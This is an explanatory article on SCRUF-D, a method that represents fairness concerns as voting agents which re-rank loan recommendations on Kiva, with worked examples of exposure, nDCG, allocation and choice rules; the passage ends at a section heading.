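# Fairness Concerns as Voting Agents in Recommender Systems

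## Recommender systems, fairness to those recommended, and voting rules

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for one person from a catalogue too large to read through. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest films, and job sites use them to suggest vacancies. For a long time, researchers judged these lists mainly by how well they suited the person receiving them. More recently, researchers have also considered whether the lists are fair to the people whose items are included or left out. One proposal treats each idea of fairness as a voter and the recommender as another, and uses a voting rule to decide the final order.

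### Ranking and re-ranking

A typical recommender gives each item a score that predicts how much the user would like it, then sorts the items from highest score to lowest. One long-standing way to predict the score, described in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021), finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and averages their ratings of the item, giving closer matches more weight. Other methods compare an item's description with those of items the user chose before.

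Re-ranking means changing the order of that list before the user sees it. Suppose the recommender gives one loan a score of 0.6 and another, from a neglected country, 0.5. A re-ranker that adds 0.2 to every loan from that country would raise the second loan to 0.7 and place it above the first. Re-ranking doesn't change the recommender's model, so engineers can add a goal, drop one or change its weight without retraining the model or knowing how it works. However, a re-ranker that receives only the recommender's top 50 items cannot promote the 51st.

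### Who is on each side of the list

Much of the research on the voting approach grew out of work with Kiva, a US nonprofit that raises small loans from the public for people whom banks serve badly. By early 2026, Kiva had lent $2.4 billion from 2.1 million lenders to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026, *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*). Lenders browse loan requests on the site and put in $25 or more, which they can lend again when the borrower repays. Kiva recommends loans in search results, in rows on its web pages and in emails to lenders who have repaid funds available to lend again.

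Researchers call the people who receive recommendations consumers and the people behind the recommended items providers. At Kiva, the recommended items are loan requests, so the lenders are the consumers and the borrowers are the providers. Local lending partners, usually microfinance institutions or charities, act as intermediaries. Many of them pay the borrower before Kiva's lenders fund the loan, so a request that goes unfunded tends to hurt the partner's next borrowers more than the borrower who made it.

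Fairness can concern consumers or providers. One group of lenders might get worse recommendations than another, which is a consumer-side problem, or lenders might rarely see loans from certain countries, which is a provider-side problem. Most of the Kiva research deals with providers.

Fairness can also apply to groups or to individuals. Group fairness requires that loans from a named set of countries, taken together, get a target share of recommendation slots. Individual fairness requires that similar loans get similar treatment. The two can conflict. Two borrowers might want the same sum for the same purpose and be equally likely to repay, but one lives in a country that lenders tend to skip. A rule that promotes every loan from that country helps the group but treats two nearly identical requests differently.

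### Exposure

Providers compete for exposure, the attention an item is likely to get from its place on the list. People look mostly at the top, so exposure drops with each step down. A common model gives position $j$ a weight of $1/\log_2(1+j)$, which comes to 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.43 for fourth.

Exposure creates a fairness problem in rankings that yes-or-no classifiers do not have. A classifier that screens job applicants can accept everyone above a threshold, but a ranking has only one first place, as *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) points out. A ranking therefore has to put people who are practically tied in different positions, which turns a small difference between them into a larger difference in exposure.

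Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, show how far this can go with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, meaning that 80%, 79% and 78% of employers would find them suitable. Three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 would pass all six. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places, where their exposure averages 0.71, against 0.39 for the women. A gap of 0.03 in relevance has cost the women about 45% of the exposure that the men get. (Singh and Joachims put the shortfall at 30%, which is roughly the absolute gap between the two averages.)

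No fixed order of the six can give everybody the same exposure, but a series of orders can come close. If the site shows the men first to half the employers and the women first to the other half, both groups have an average exposure of 0.55. The survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a general version of this idea called amortized fairness, under which the total attention an item receives over many rankings should be proportional to its total relevance over the same rankings. A system that pursues amortized fairness therefore has to keep track of what it has already shown.

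### What the user loses

Re-ranking moves items away from the order that the recommender predicted the user would like best, so researchers need a number for the cost. The usual one is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It borrows the position weights above. Each item contributes its relevance times the weight of its place:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{j} \frac{\text{rel}_j}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

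Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

Suppose a recommender lists three loans in the order A, B, C, and the lender wants A and C (relevance 1) but not B (relevance 0). The list scores 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order, A, C, B, would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. If a re-ranker moves B to the top because it comes from a neglected country, the new order, B, A, C, scores 0 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13, and nDCG falls to 0.69.

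That is a large loss, but it isn't typical, because the lender had no interest in B at all. For the six applicants, putting all three women first gives an nDCG of 0.99, so employers lose about 1%, while the women's average exposure rises from 0.39 to 0.71. When predicted scores are close, a re-ranker can shift a lot of exposure with little loss in ranking quality.

Most published nDCG figures come from historical records. Researchers hide part of each user's past choices and check whether the system ranks those items highly. The records reflect what an earlier system displayed, and users can't pick loans they never saw, so the method probably overstates what users lose when unfamiliar items move up. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a live test at Kiva that gives this some support. For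 20 days in 2021, some visitors saw a row of loans with a high predicted chance of missing full funding that day. It took the second slot on the page, where other visitors saw a popular row of group loans. Logged-in visitors added loans from the new row to their baskets 38% more often than comparison visitors did from the group-loan row, and anonymous visitors did so 126% more often. Activity in the other rows did not change significantly.

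The test has its own limits. It counted baskets, not completed loans, and it added a separate row, whereas a re-ranker would have reordered an existing one. Kiva's visitors came to the site to do some good, so a shop's customers might be less receptive.

### Which loans Kiva's lenders pass over

Lenders on Kiva fund some kinds of loans faster than others. In *Mitigating Bias in Online Microfinance Platforms*, Sarkar and Alvari (2020) examined 143,856 loans posted between 2010 and 2014, which took an average of 12.5 days to reach full funding. After adjusting for features of the loan and the economy of the borrower's country, they estimated that retail loans took 4 days longer to fill than loans in other sectors, and arts loans 6 days less. In their simpler regressions, women's loans filled about 4 days faster than men's, and larger loans took longer. Because these estimates come from observational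 data, unmeasured differences between sectors could explain part of the gap.

*The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) reports similar patterns from interviews with 23 Kiva employees. One had heard lenders refuse to support a beauty salon because it didn't feel important. Another noted that loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia fill more slowly than loans in Africa. Kiva's internal research found that loans above $5,000 are often very productive, since many go to cooperatives, but lenders like them less because $25 covers a smaller share of the total.

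A recommender trained on past lending will learn these habits too and show lenders more of what they already fund. One of the employees worried about this cycle.

### Why one fixed measure fails

The standard engineering answer is to write down a fairness measure and have the system optimize accuracy subject to it. Burke, Voida and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice*, argued that this fits real organizations poorly, because different people bring competing claims. At Kiva there are plenty of them. Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, list seven possible concerns, each with some support in the staff interviews, though none of them is a commitment by Kiva. Five show the range:

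| Concern | Side | Group or individual | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders should see loans from countries with low funding rates | Provider | Group | Exposure of those loans |
| Borrowers likelier to repay should get more exposure | Provider | Individual | Exposure in proportion to the chance of repayment |
| All countries should appear | Provider | Individual | Share of countries that the lists cover |
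| No group of lenders should bear more of the accuracy loss | Consumer | Group | Accuracy loss in each group |
| Riskier loans should go to lenders who accept risk | Consumer | Individual | Match between loan risk and lender |

A single formula could not capture these fairness concerns without losing the differences between them. They measure different things on different sides of the market, and some conflict. Several Kiva employees told Smith and colleagues that high-impact loans often carry a high risk, so giving loans exposure in proportion to their chance of repayment could mean less exposure for the borrowers Kiva exists to reach.

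People can disagree even about which group a fairness concern should favor. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, which is a reason to promote their loans. But on Kiva, women's requests fill faster than men's, so there is also a case for promoting men's loans. Anyone who builds in a single measure of gender fairness has to decide whether it should reflect disadvantage worldwide or on the site.

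Fairness concerns can also differ in how they add up over time. Aird and colleagues give the example of a news site. Readers should perhaps see rural and urban stories in fair proportion over the months, which an average can capture. They should perhaps also see a range of viewpoints in each day's headlines, but a week of one side followed by a week of the other would average out as balanced even though no single day was.

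An organization may find it hard to agree in advance on how to weight different fairness concerns. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues ran three workshops with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025. Each group chose three indicators of fairness, but judging overall fairness across the three was harder because nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. One participant proposed starting with some weights and adjusting them. The employees also raised concerns that reordering loans cannot address, such as whether a smiling photograph gives a borrower an unfair advantage.

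How easily a system can serve a fairness concern changes over time, depending on which loans are available, which lenders arrive and what recent lists have contained. A lender who has funded projects in 20 countries will probably accept a loan from another country, while one who has only lent in Central America may not. A fixed rule gives the concern the same weight for both, so it misses an opportunity with the first lender and makes the second lender's recommendations worse.

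Working out fair lists for all users in advance does not solve this, because the lists people see may still be unfair. Aird and colleagues point out that the lists that would have helped a neglected group may go unused because the users they were meant for never log in.

### Social choice

When several fairness concerns have different preferences, a recommender system must still produce one list. This is a problem of social choice, the long-standing study by economists and political theorists of how to turn the preferences of several parties into one decision. *Computational Social Choice* (Baumeister, Berker and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's computational branch with attention to practical use. That branch has applications in city budgeting, the selection of citizens' assemblies and group recommendations.

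A voting rule turns voters' preferences into a winner or a ranking, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose five voters rank three options. Two prefer A to B to C, two prefer C to B to A, and one prefers B to A to C. Counting first choices puts B last, with one vote against two each for A and C. Comparing the options in pairs puts B first, because three of the five voters prefer B to A and three prefer B to C. The same applies when fairness concerns vote on a list of loans, so choosing a rule is partly a decision about which loans rank highest.

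Social choice also covers deciding how to divide goods or opportunities among several claimants who want the same ones. Real examples include the allocation of classrooms and telescope time. On Kiva, the opportunity is a lender's visit. Every fairness concern could use that visit to promote its own loans, but the recommendation list is short, and some lenders suit some concerns better than others.

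Aird and colleagues designed their system, Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic (SCRUF-D), around both problems. It represents each concern by a software component called a fairness agent. The system first divides lenders' visits among the agents, then combines the preferences of the agents assigned to each visit with the recommender's list in a vote. The recommender takes part in every vote and would normally carry the most weight, because lenders who keep seeing loans they don't care for may leave, reducing the money available to all borrowers.

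## What a fairness agent is

Every fairness agent in SCRUF-D starts from a fairness concern, which Aird and colleagues define as one type of fairness, sought for one aspect of the recommendations and evaluated in one way. For Kiva, a concern could be "Loans from the countries with the lowest funding rates should fill 30% of recommendation slots." Here the type is group fairness, the aspect is geography, and the evaluation is a count of loans in past recommendation lists. "Kiva should be fair to neglected countries" is too vague to be a concern because it gives no way to tell whether Kiva has succeeded. Changing the type, aspect or evaluation produces a different concern, which needs its own agent.

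### The three functions

A fairness agent consists of three functions, written $f_i = \{m_i, c_i, R_i\}$ for agent $i$:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness score, $m$ | The record of past lists and past allocations | A number from 0 (totally unfair) to 1 (the target is met) |
| Compatibility, $c$ | The arriving user's profile | A number from 0 to 1, where 1 marks the most receptive user |
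| Preference, $R$ | The user's profile and an item | A score of zero or more, higher for items the agent favors |

For each earlier visit, the record holds the recommender's list, the agents' lists, the final list and the weight each agent received. In the published experiments, $m$ covers only a fixed window of recent visits.

These functions can be simple, as in the agent for health loans that Aird and colleagues sketch. Its fairness score compares health loans' share of recent lists with their share of Kiva's inventory. If health loans make up 20% of the inventory but only 10% of recommendations, a proportional version of the score is 0.5. The preference function gives 1 to any health loan and 0 to any other loan. Compatibility is higher for lenders who have spread their money across sectors.

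A gender parity agent's preference function $R$ favors women's loans when recent lists have shown too few women, and men's loans when they have shown too few men. The formal definition gives $R$ only a user and an item, so an engineer who builds this agent would also have to supply the record of past lists.

The word "agent" comes from research on multi-agent systems. A 2026 blog post, *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, warns readers not to picture a language model with a browser and a memory. The health agent does arithmetic on lists of loans and can't converse, make plans or change its own target.

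Designers also have to choose which items $R$ scores. Scoring the whole catalogue, rather than only the recommender's list, lets an agent bring in loans from outside that list, but the other voters may have no scores for them. Aird and colleagues suggest giving such items a default score, or requiring the recommender to always return a minimum number of items that the active agents favor.

### Where the concerns come from

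Aird and colleagues want organizations to find their fairness concerns by consulting their mission and the people they affect. At Kiva, the first step was a study in which Smith and colleagues interviewed 23 employees from nine teams, working in five countries. Kiva's head of data science, a co-author, suggested the first interviewees, and the researchers found the rest through them. The researchers asked each person how fairness came into their job and what made it difficult. They kept recruiting until they had covered every team involved in recommending loans and new interviews added no new themes.

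The researchers first tried to sort the answers by stakeholder, but the same concern often served several groups. Sorting by the reasoning behind each answer worked better, and gave four kinds:

- **Consequences.** Kiva should do the most good or lose the least money. It scores loans for impact using the type of loan, the country's poverty and the lending partner's record.
- **Equal opportunity.** Kiva should help the borrowers whom other sources of finance miss. One employee described this as looking for the gaps in funding.
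- **Character.** Lenders judge which borrowers deserve a loan. Some are comfortable doing this, while others feel paralyzed by the choice.
- **Duty.** Kiva is responsible for the rules it sets. One employee rejected the idea that the market alone decides who gets funded, because Kiva curates the loans and built the algorithm that orders them.

These kinds of reasoning can conflict. Equal opportunity may require recommending borrowers whom lenders don't consider worthy. It can also threaten Kiva's income, since lenders steered toward risky loans may feel misled if they lose money. Employees disagreed about some of the conflicts. Several thought higher-impact loans were riskier, but one pointed out that $25 lent to a safe borrower gets repaid and can fund another loan, so low risk can also mean more impact.

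The interviews did not produce working measures. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), a paper on designing recommenders together with the people they affect, notes that such interviews give designers general categories of fairness, which take further steps to turn into software. To build an agent that fills funding gaps, someone has to decide which countries have a gap, how much exposure would close it and over what period to measure it.

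To classify the reasons behind concerns, Aird and colleagues use a different set of four logics, from the economist Hervé Moulin's work on dividing resources fairly:

| Moulin's logic | Why a group or person should get more | Kiva concern |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous right | An outside rule requires it | Men's and women's loans appear in proportion to their numbers, to comply with fair-lending rules |
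| Compensation | They have suffered a harm or an extra cost | Loans with long repayment periods get extra exposure, because lenders avoid tying up their money |
| Reward | They have performed well | Loans to large cooperatives get extra exposure, because they do a lot for development |
| Fitness | They can make the best use of it | Riskier loans go to lenders who tolerate risk |

The exogenous-right example is hypothetical, since Kiva's fairness requirements come from its mission and not from regulators.

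Moulin's logics don't appear in the three functions. Aird and colleagues classify exposure for countries with low funding rates as compensation, and exposure for sectors with low funding rates as exogenous right. Yet the two agents could run the same code, with one checking a loan's country and the other its sector. The logic matters earlier, when people set the target. Compensation can justify more than a proportional share, and it gives a reason to stop once lenders no longer neglect the group, whereas a legal requirement would hold until the law changed.

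### Two agents for geographic fairness

Two people can both want geographic fairness and still need different agents. For example, one of the concerns Aird and colleagues list is exposure for countries with low funding rates, taken as a group, while another is whether recommendation lists cover all countries.

Suppose Kiva had loans from ten countries, three of them with low funding rates. The low-funding agent has a target of 30% of slots, and its fairness score is the share of that target reached, up to a maximum of 1. The coverage agent's fairness score is the share of the ten countries that appear at all. Here is how they would score three different histories of 100 slots:

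| What the 100 slots contained | Low-funding agent | Coverage agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 for one low-funded country, 70 for two other countries | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 for the three low-funded countries, 94 for the other seven, with every country shown | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 15 for one low-funded country, 85 for two other countries | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the first two histories, one agent has met its target while the other is far from it. In the third, both fall short, but they can still score the same loan differently. For example, the low-funding agent gives a 1 to a loan from the low-funded country that already has 15 slots and a 0 to a loan from a well-funded country that has none. The coverage agent does the reverse. Both would give a 1 to a loan from either of the two low-funded countries that haven't appeared yet.

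A designer who merged the two into a single "geographic fairness" score would have to settle this disagreement in advance, whereas with separate agents the voting rule and the weights settle it at each visit.

### Measuring compatibility

An agent needs a way to identify which users are likely to accept its items. SCRUF-D's designers have tried two methods, both based on the user's past choices.

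The first uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of choices is. If a share $p$ of a lender's past loans went to low-funded countries, the entropy is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when all the loans are of one kind and 1 when they split evenly. High entropy suggests that the lender is flexible and so a good target.

Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, used frequency instead. They took the share of a user's history made up of liked items with the feature and divided it by the average for that feature. They counted every funded loan as liked and, in a film dataset, every film rated above 3. The table compares the two measures for lenders who have each made ten loans, if the average lender makes two in ten to low-funded countries:

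| Loans to low-funded countries | Entropy | Frequency relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.47 | 4.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 5 |

The measures score the most committed lenders differently. Entropy gives 0 both to someone who lends only to low-funded countries and to someone who never lends to them, which is odd if compatibility means willingness to fund such loans. Frequency ranks the first lender highest. But a decent recommender probably shows that lender plenty of those loans already, so the agent may have little to add. Entropy gives higher scores to people with mixed habits, whose lists an agent has more room to change.

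The researchers then normalize the frequency figures across features for each user. If that means scaling them to sum to 1, a lender with 2.5 for low-funded countries and 0.5 for large loans gets 0.83 and 0.17. A lender with 0.5 and 0.1 gets the same pair, despite showing much less interest in either. The normalized figures therefore indicate which concern suits a lender best, but not whether any of them suits the lender well.

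Compatibility can also express fairness to users. Aird and colleagues describe a risk-reduction agent that reports higher compatibility for lenders with low risk tolerance, so it mainly affects their recommendation lists.

### Cases that strain the definition

The preference function scores one item at a time, but some concerns are about the whole list. Aird and colleagues' example agent for African loans counts a list as fair if it has at least one loan from Africa. Its preference function gives 1 to every African loan, so it promotes the second and third as strongly as the first, even though one is enough. *Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Burke, Mattei and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on SCRUF-D, considered letting agents have preferences over entire lists. The number of possible lists makes this difficult. Fifty loans need only 50 scores, but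 there are about 37 quadrillion ways to fill ten ordered slots from them. Burke and colleagues hoped to find useful special cases that avoid most of this complexity, and the 2024 journal paper still left list preferences to future work.

Stereotypes are harder to deal with. Suppose a news recommender must never show a reader a set of headlines that presents an ethnic group only as criminals. If one list in 100 does this, an averaged fairness score is 0.99, which makes the agent appear to need almost no help. If the score instead dropped to 0 after a single violation, the agent would respond only after a reader had seen the list, and the recommender could still outvote the agent.

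Burke and colleagues recognized that such a concern doesn't fit the assumption that fairness can add up over many lists. They wrote that the system would effectively have to allocate its agent every time and might have to override personalization altogether. That amounts to a veto, and a filter applied before the vote would probably work better. They also say in the paper that, for their purposes, they can handle concerns about how a system represents people in the same way as provider-side fairness. That works when a group appears too rarely over a month, but not when a list must never appear.

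An agent built to do harm can also meet the definition. Someone could reverse the low-funding agent so that it favors loans from countries that lenders already prefer and reports unfairness whenever those loans fall below 90% of slots. It would still have a fairness score from 0 to 1, a compatibility function and a preference over items. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that SCRUF-D has no built-in idea of fairness and could not detect such an agent. They rely on the people who create the agents, and assume that everyone works for one organization and means well. The same assumption lets them set aside agents that misstate their preferences to gain an advantage.

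### Who gets an agent

If the architecture can't distinguish good concerns from bad ones, the choice of which concerns get an agent matters a lot. In the blog post on Burke's work, the author objects that someone still has to choose the concerns, the measures and the groups, and concludes that "SCRUF-D does not solve the political part of fairness". But the author thinks the design makes that part more visible, and counts this as a strength.

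Anyone with access can read the targets and scores of concerns that have agents, but a concern without an agent has no score. One Kiva employee told Smith and colleagues that small business owners in the United States are systematically underfunded on the site. If no agent covers these owners, every fairness score could be 1 even if they went unfunded.

The designers propose that, before building any agents, an organization should ask internal and external stakeholders about their concerns and decide which have priority. This is reasonable, but so far they have carried out only part of it. Smith and colleagues interviewed employees, who could offer only secondhand accounts of what lenders and borrowers consider fair. The researchers left two pilot interviews, one with a lender and one with an employee of a lending partner, out of their analysis. In their paper on heterogeneous fairness, Aird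 and colleagues called their choice of metrics "somewhat arbitrary" and said they had not yet completed the full cycle of consultation.

The later workshops by Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues also involved only Kiva employees. The researchers had no access to lenders' information, for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers around the world raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. They also warned that careless consultation could give too much influence to whoever is loudest or has the most free time.

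Only some of the ideas from the workshops fit the three functions. One participant suggested rotating loans like stalls at a farmers' market, so that each gets a good position for the same number of days. An agent could track those days and promote loans that hadn't had their turn. Another participant wanted lenders to decide for themselves whether Kiva should choose loans for them. No agent can represent that request, because agents can only affect which loans rank highest, not who controls the ranking.

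*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), an outside paper on collective control of AI, notes that domain experts choose SCRUF-D's agents and proposes that each agent could instead represent a group of stakeholders. Somebody would still have to write and tune the functions for each group. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (October 2026) left SCRUF-D out of its experimental comparison because the researchers would have had to design and calibrate the agents and their voting separately for each of four datasets.

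## How the two stages produce a recommendation

Once an organization has built its fairness agents, SCRUF-D runs them each time a user arrives. On Kiva, one cycle would work like this:

1. A lender opens the site. The recommender scores loans for that lender and sorts them into a list.
2. Each fairness agent computes its fairness score from the record of recent visits, and its compatibility from the lender's profile.
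3. The allocation rule turns those numbers into a weight for each agent.
4. Every agent with a weight above zero scores the loans.
5. The choice rule combines the agents' lists with the recommender's, and the lender sees the top of the resulting ranking.
6. The system adds the lists and weights to its record, which changes the fairness scores for the next visit.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the allocation stage, and steps 4 and 5 the choice stage.

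### The two functions

Aird and colleagues write the allocation rule as

$$\mathcal{A}\left(\mathcal{F},\ m_{\mathcal{F}}(\vec{L},\vec{H}),\ c_{\mathcal{F}}(\omega)\right)\rightarrow\beta$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of agents, $m_{\mathcal{F}}(\vec{L},\vec{H})$ stands for their fairness scores given the record so far, and $c_{\mathcal{F}}(\omega)$ for their compatibility with a user whose profile is $\omega$. The output, $\beta$, gives each agent a nonnegative weight. The weights sum to 1, so a designer can use them as shares of influence or as the probabilities in a lottery that picks one agent. If every agent has met its target, however, all the weights are zero.

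The choice rule is

$$\mathcal{C}(\ell,\ \beta,\ \ell_{\mathcal{F}})\rightarrow\ell_{\mathcal{C}}$$

The second stage takes the recommender's list $\ell$, the allocation weights $\beta$ and the agents' lists $\ell_{\mathcal{F}}$, and returns the final list $\ell_{\mathcal{C}}$. The designer sets the recommender weight, λ, in advance as part of the rule, so it is not an input.

The system records the lists in the choice history $\vec{L}$ and the weights in the allocation history $\vec{H}$. In the published experiments, the fairness scores depend only on what the system displayed. Showing a lender an African loan raises the Africa agent's fairness score even if the lender ignores it.

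The allocation rule, as written, doesn't take the recommender's current list as an input, so it can give a visit to an agent that has nothing on that list to promote. It also compares fairness scores directly, so 0.5 from the health agent counts the same as 0.5 from the Africa agent, even though one measures a share of slots and the other a share of lists. Aird and colleagues call this a "somewhat strong assumption", but say it is weaker than putting fairness on the same scale as revenue.

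### Six loans and three lenders

Burke and colleagues introduced a small example that the 2024 journal paper repeats. The catalogue has six loans, and the recommender gives them these scores for the first lender:

| Loan | Region | Borrower | Sector | Amount | Recommender's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Africa | Man | Agriculture | $5,000–$10,000 | 0 |
| v2 | Africa | Woman | Health | $500–$1,000 | 0 |
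| v3 | Middle East | Woman | Clothing | $0–$500 | 0.3 |
| v4 | Central America | Woman | Clothing | $5,000–$10,000 | 0.5 |
| v5 | Central America | Woman | Health | $0–$500 | 0.3 |
| v6 | Middle East | Woman | Clothing | $0–$500 | 0.6 |

There are four agents: the health, Africa and gender parity agents described earlier, and one that aims for at least one loan over $5,000 in every list. Each lender sees three loans. A lottery picks one agent per visit, with better odds for agents that have low fairness scores and high compatibility. The choice rule is a weighted sum:

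$$\text{final score} = 0.75\times\text{recommender's score} + 0.25\times\text{agent's score}$$

The first lender has made only small loans, in many sectors but all in Central America and the Middle East. The gender parity agent starts with a fairness score of 1, so the lottery cannot pick it. The other three agents start at 0.5. The Africa and large-loan agents have low compatibility with this lender, so the lottery is most likely to pick the health agent, and the example assumes that it does. The health agent gives v2 and v5 a score of 1 and every other item a score of 0.

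The second lender has similar tastes and gets the same scores from the recommender. By now the health and large-loan agents are at 1, gender parity is at 0.9 and Africa is at 0.25, because the first list contained no African loan. This time the lottery picks the Africa agent, which scores v1 and v2 at 1. The table gives the final scores for both visits:

| Loan | Recommender's part | First lender (health agent) | Second lender (Africa agent) |
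|---|---|---|---|
| v6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| v4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| v5 | 0.225 | **0.475** | 0.225 |
| v3 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| v1 | 0 | 0 | **0.25** |
| v2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first lender sees v5, v6 and then v4. The second sees v6, v4 and then v1, which beats v2 in a random tie-break. When the third lender arrives in the example, all four agents are at 1, so none of them acts and the lender sees the recommender's list unchanged.

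The recommender already had v5 in third place, tied with v3, so the health agent mostly changed its position. Moving from third to first doubles a loan's exposure under the usual position weights, but it doesn't raise the health agent's fairness score, which counts slots and ignores position. The Africa agent added a loan that would not otherwise have been on the list. If the recommender's scores are the lender's true preferences, the two agents reduce accuracy by about the same amount, with an nDCG of 0.87 for the first list and 0.86 for the second.

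The example doesn't account for the fact that a lender who has never funded an African loan has a compatibility of exactly 0 when compatibility is measured by entropy. An allocation rule that multiplied unfairness by compatibility would then never pick the Africa agent for either lender, so the example needs a compatibility that is low but above zero.

### The recommender always votes

Because the recommender takes part in every vote, its weight can determine whether an agent has any effect on the list. With λ at 0.8 instead of 0.75, the two African loans would have scored 0.2 each for the second lender, behind v3 and v5 at 0.24. The Africa agent would have been allocated to that visit without getting any loans onto the list. The African loans tie with v3 and v5 when λ is about 0.77.

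Aird and colleagues expect some visits to go this way, because they give the user's interests priority. Burke and colleagues call the goal "fairness-enhanced recommendation", meaning that the system should do better on each concern than the recommender would alone, but need not score perfectly on any of them.

A single fixed λ is a crude way to strike this balance. Aird, All and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* that the agents may have no influence on the ranking if λ is too high, and that accuracy may suffer too much if it is too low. They suggest that the system learn the weight by trial and error, and say that the best balance may shift as an organization adds agents.

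### Agents rank only what the recommender returns

In the 2023 experiments, the agents scored only the items on the recommender's list. For each Kiva lender, the recommender returned 50 candidates from a dataset of 2,673 items, and the agents could reorder those 50 but could not add others.

Choosing only from the recommender's candidates keeps out loans that the recommender rates as very poor matches for the lender, and every voter evaluates every candidate. This restriction also limits what an agent can achieve. Suppose the lender sees ten loans and the large-loan agent has a target of 20%. If only one of the 50 candidates is a large loan, large loans can make up at most 10% of the final list, even if the agent has all the weight.

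In the six-loan example, the cap has no effect because the recommender returned the whole catalogue, including two loans it scored at 0. If it had returned only the four loans with positive scores, the Africa agent would have had no loans to promote.

About 4% of the items in the Kiva dataset are large loans, so a random list of 50 candidates would include two on average. The recommender in the experiments tends to favor popular items, so the real lists may well have had fewer. In the journal paper's Kiva experiment, twelve combinations of allocation and choice rules produced only six distinct results. Aird and colleagues suspect that the lists contained too few protected items for the rules to produce very different results. Still, eleven of the twelve combinations came within 1% of both fairness targets or exceeded them, so the candidate lists can't have limited the agents much in that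 experiment, though they could with higher targets or a narrower recommender.

Engineers can loosen the cap by asking the recommender for more candidates, or remove it by letting agents score the whole catalogue.

### Fairness over a moving window

In the 2023 study, fairness scores covered the last 100 visits, with each new visit replacing the oldest.

The length of the window can decide which agent acts. The example simply assumes that all four agents have reached 1 when the third lender arrives. Scoring the two lists from the example gives a different answer, if health and gender parity scores are shares divided by their targets:

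| Agent | Last list only | Both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0 | 0.5 |
| Africa | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gender parity | 0.8 | 1 |
| Large loans | 1 | 1 |

With a window of one list, the health agent has the greatest need. With a window of two, the health and Africa agents are equally far from their targets. Neither window satisfies all four agents.

Fairness scores fluctuate more when the window is short. Suppose each list has ten slots and an agent's target is 20%. Over ten visits, the target is 20 slots, so a single list full of protected items can raise the fairness score by 0.5. Over 100 visits, the target is 200 slots, and the same list adds at most 0.05. A longer window gives steadier scores, but they respond more slowly when the mix of users changes. The window also limits the computation needed for allocation, since the agents use only the lists within it.

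A moving window also drops older visits from the score. If lists fall short of the target for African loans for 500 visits and then meet it for the next 100, the Africa agent's score returns to 1 and the earlier shortfall no longer counts. This suits a concern about how the site treats borrowers now, but it works less well for compensating past neglect, which would need a much longer window or a temporary increase in the target.

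### Acting on arrival or balancing a batch

Many fairness methods compute recommendation lists for all users in one batch, balance accuracy and fairness across the whole batch, and store the lists until users log in. SCRUF-D instead balances accuracy and fairness at each visit, because a balanced batch may not stay balanced if some of its users don't log in.

For example, a batch method could meet a 20% target for African loans across 1,000 lenders by giving the 400 most flexible lenders lists that are half African loans and showing none to the other 600. If 100 lenders log in that week and only ten are from the flexible group, African loans get 5% of the slots people see, although the batch calculation would still show 20%. In SCRUF-D, the Africa agent's fairness score would fall toward 0.25 during the week, which would give the agent more influence over later recommendations. The system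 might then have to promote African loans to less interested lenders, which would make its recommendations somewhat less accurate.

Stored lists can also go out of date as the catalogue changes. On Kiva, a loan on a lender's list might reach full funding before the lender logs in.

A batch method can save a neglected loan for the lender who suits it best because it considers all lenders at once, whereas SCRUF-D has information only about the lender who has just arrived. An agent with a low fairness score might therefore act on a mildly interested lender on Monday when a much keener one was due on Tuesday. If the keen lender instead arrives while the agent's score is 1, the agent does not act, and there may not be another such lender for weeks. Aird and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest that an agent whose compatible users are rare should probably act whenever one appears,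 whatever its fairness score. To do that, the allocation rule would need a forecast of who is likely to arrive.

The experiments don't show how much batching helps or hurts. Aird and colleagues compared SCRUF-D with a batch method called Multi-FR, but Multi-FR also generates its own recommendations, so differences in the results could come from the recommender rather than the batching. The experiments also appear to have served every user in each dataset, which leaves out users who never show up, the main argument against batching.

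Batches work best when the system sends recommendations to every user, as in a mass email. The 2023 study makes an exception for this case because every list in the batch goes out, which preserves the planned balance. A batch method could therefore suit Kiva's emails to lenders even if the website used SCRUF-D.

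## Allocation rules: which concern acts on which user

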